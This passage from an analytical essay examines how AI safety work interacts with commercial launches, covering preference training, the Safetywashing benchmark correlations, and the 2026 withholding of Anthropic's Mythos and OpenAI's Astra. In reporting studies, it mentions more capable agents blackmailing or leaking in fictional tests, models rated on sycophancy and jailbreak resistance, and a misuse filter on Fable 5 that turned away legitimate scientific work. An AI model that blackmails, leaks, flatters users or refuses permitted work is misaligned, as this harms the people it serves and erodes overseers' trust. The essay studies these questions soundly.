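Some safety work causes little conflict because customers want the result. The best example is training models on human preferences. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, which is a basic problem in alignment. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which behaviour was better. A separate program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways that the program scored highly.

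The same method made chatbots usable. A language model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a model's answers, then trained it to give answers like those they ranked highest. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method later that year.

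The 2022 experiment slightly reduced toxic language but did not significantly improve results on bias tests. In this case, research with roots in long-term safety gave OpenAI a better product without solving a present harm. That supports the critics' suspicion, but it does not show that the researchers had commercial motives.

Fairness work can improve products too. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that Microsoft's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in 20.8% of photographs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on an updated version and found an error rate of about 1.5%. Google has even advertised its Pixel phones on how well their cameras photograph darker skin.

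These examples help explain why ethics staff often presented their requests to product teams as quality improvements. They had less success when a fix made the product slower, less accurate or less exciting. Catastrophic-risk staff probably have the same experience. A business wants an AI agent that stays within its instructions, but gets little direct benefit from a model that refuses to discuss viruses.

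### How closely safety tests track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues measured part of this overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024) by asking whether models that do better on safety tests are simply more capable. They worked with the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

The researchers gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety test.

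The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated. For three models that rank 1, 2, 3 on ability and 1, 3, 2 on safety, it is 50%. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly measures little beyond general ability. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

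| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Correct answers when the text settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite attempts to trick the model | −31.4% |
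| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes when the text leaves the matter open | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined mainly tracked general ability. A company can raise its scores on those tests by building a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

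The division between tests that tracked ability and tests that didn't did not match the division between catastrophic risk and present harms. Preference tests rewarded work that companies would do anyway, while the bias tests mostly did not. Models' knowledge useful for weapons grew with their ability, so a developer has more to guard against with each better model. This result is nearly true by definition, because the test counts a wrong answer as safe.

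These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they don't measure how much a fix costs or how long it delays a launch. More capable models may also have had more safety training, which would make the effect of capability harder to isolate.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Results on BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test that companies report with a new commercial model. A developer can therefore appear to make progress on bias without working on it, so safetywashing is a problem for present harms too.

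*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models from 2024 and 2025 acting as agents. Models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). The analysis was exploratory and covered only about 20 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also notes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack.

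Models do not have to behave worse as they become more capable. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaved much better in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI needed years of alignment research and some weeks of delay to achieve this, and GPT-6.1 Astra then behaved worse again.

### Other reasons for withholding Mythos and Astra

Sceptics have suggested that the companies withheld these models for publicity, because they were short of computing power, or because the government pressed them.

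The newsletter article on Mythos compared Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and found "elements of a publicity stunt", but accepted that the caution might be justified. Anthropic published a 244-page report on a model the public could not use. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had already accused the company of self-serving "fear-mongering". 404 Media wrote that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with him, because frightening claims make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful.

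Anthropic also spent money on the restricted release, giving its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donating $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. Free credits can be good marketing. But Axios, citing The Information, reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, so they evidently did not think that talk of danger helped the business. Another investor called the warnings credible.

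Publicity explains the Astra delay less well. OpenAI's account of the slowdown drew attention to the break-in at Hugging Face, which embarrassed the company. OpenAI said in August that it was announcing the risk because it thought transparency was important. The Wall Street Journal reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI did. But NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI confirmed the news a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The meeting gave the company a reason to look responsible that week.

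A shortage of computing power is the best-supported alternative explanation for the delay to Mythos. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public before the announcement, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive" to serve. The company wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and Claude had become less reliable because server capacity had not kept up with demand.

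Sacks and other officials also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026) and maintained that the restriction was purely about safety (Lee, *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, 2026).

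Judging by the draft, Anthropic would probably have needed some weeks to make Mythos cheaper even if the model had no hacking ability, so safety does not explain all nine weeks of the delay. But a shortage of servers does not explain why Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that turned away some legitimate scientific work, since it could have limited demand by charging more.

There is much less evidence of this kind for Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that trouble with new Nvidia hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time. Brockman replied, "Yes, yes," but did not mention Astra or give any dates.

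Officials helped keep Mythos restricted, though there is no public evidence that the government asked Anthropic to withhold it in April. Anthropic later wanted to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of roughly 120 organisations. The White House objected, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic described its talks with the government as collaborative.

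OpenAI was under more pressure when it slowed Astra. Members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an August article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). The administration was also reviewing new models, but the review was voluntary, and Sam Altman called it a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Political pressure probably made a delay more attractive to OpenAI, but its own test results and the break-in are enough to explain the slowdown that August.

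OpenAI also had a commercial reason to limit Astra's release without stopping it. Fortune (2026) reported that selling AI for defence against cyberattacks was a main priority for OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. Customers buying AI for that purpose would not trust a supplier whose model was helping their attackers.

### The political turn against bias work

Bias work in the United States has also lost political support since 2025, for reasons unrelated to launch dates. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accurate AI. It used Gemini's pictures of historical figures as an example, without naming Google.

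The order applies to federal purchases and doesn't forbid testing for bias. But it gives companies that sell to the government a reason to avoid changes that officials might call ideological. Since the Gemini controversy, a product manager can describe a bias fix as both a commercial and a political risk.

An earlier order may matter more inside companies. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Under these rules, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason. A typical case is software that rejects more black applicants without using race as a factor. Ethics staff had told interviewers that legal risk was their most effective argument. The order weakened that argument, though state laws and private lawsuits remain.

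Political pressure has redirected some bias work instead of ending it. After Sacks accused Anthropic of political bias, Amodei cited several studies to show that its models were not "uniquely politically biased", 404 Media reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in autumn 2025.

The orders cannot explain why Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Google closed or broke up ethics teams between 2022 and January 2024, but they make later comparisons harder. An American company that cuts its bias work in 2026 may be responding to Washington rather than to its product schedule. Government pressure went the other way on catastrophic risk that year, when the White House asked OpenAI to wait before releasing GPT-5.6.

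### A stronger version of the critique

A claim about models' abilities can replace the critics' claim about time. Catastrophic-risk work delayed launches little while models lacked the abilities that people feared, and more once models had them. This accounts for both the few delays up to 2025 and the delays of 2026.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the change could be. Suppose a company tests ten models a year, and half of the models that turn out to be dangerous have to wait four weeks for safeguards. If 5% of models are dangerous, the expected delay is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 4, or one week a year across all ten models. If 60% are dangerous, the expected delay is twelve weeks, even though the tests and the policy are the same.

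Brockman's account of OpenAI in September 2026 fits this. He said that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development", and that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

The revised critique keeps the original point that, until 2025, a company could support catastrophic-risk work with little effect on its launches, so its support was weak evidence that it would accept a long delay. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its promise to pause. The revision drops the idea that catastrophic-risk work is inherently convenient, and it implies that companies' behaviour since April 2026 is better evidence of their motives than anything they did before.

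As models became more capable in 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, pressure from the White House and faster release schedules also came within a few months of each other, and any of them could have made delays more common. Conflict between safety work and launches could become less common again if developers finish their safeguards before their models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But on 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models.
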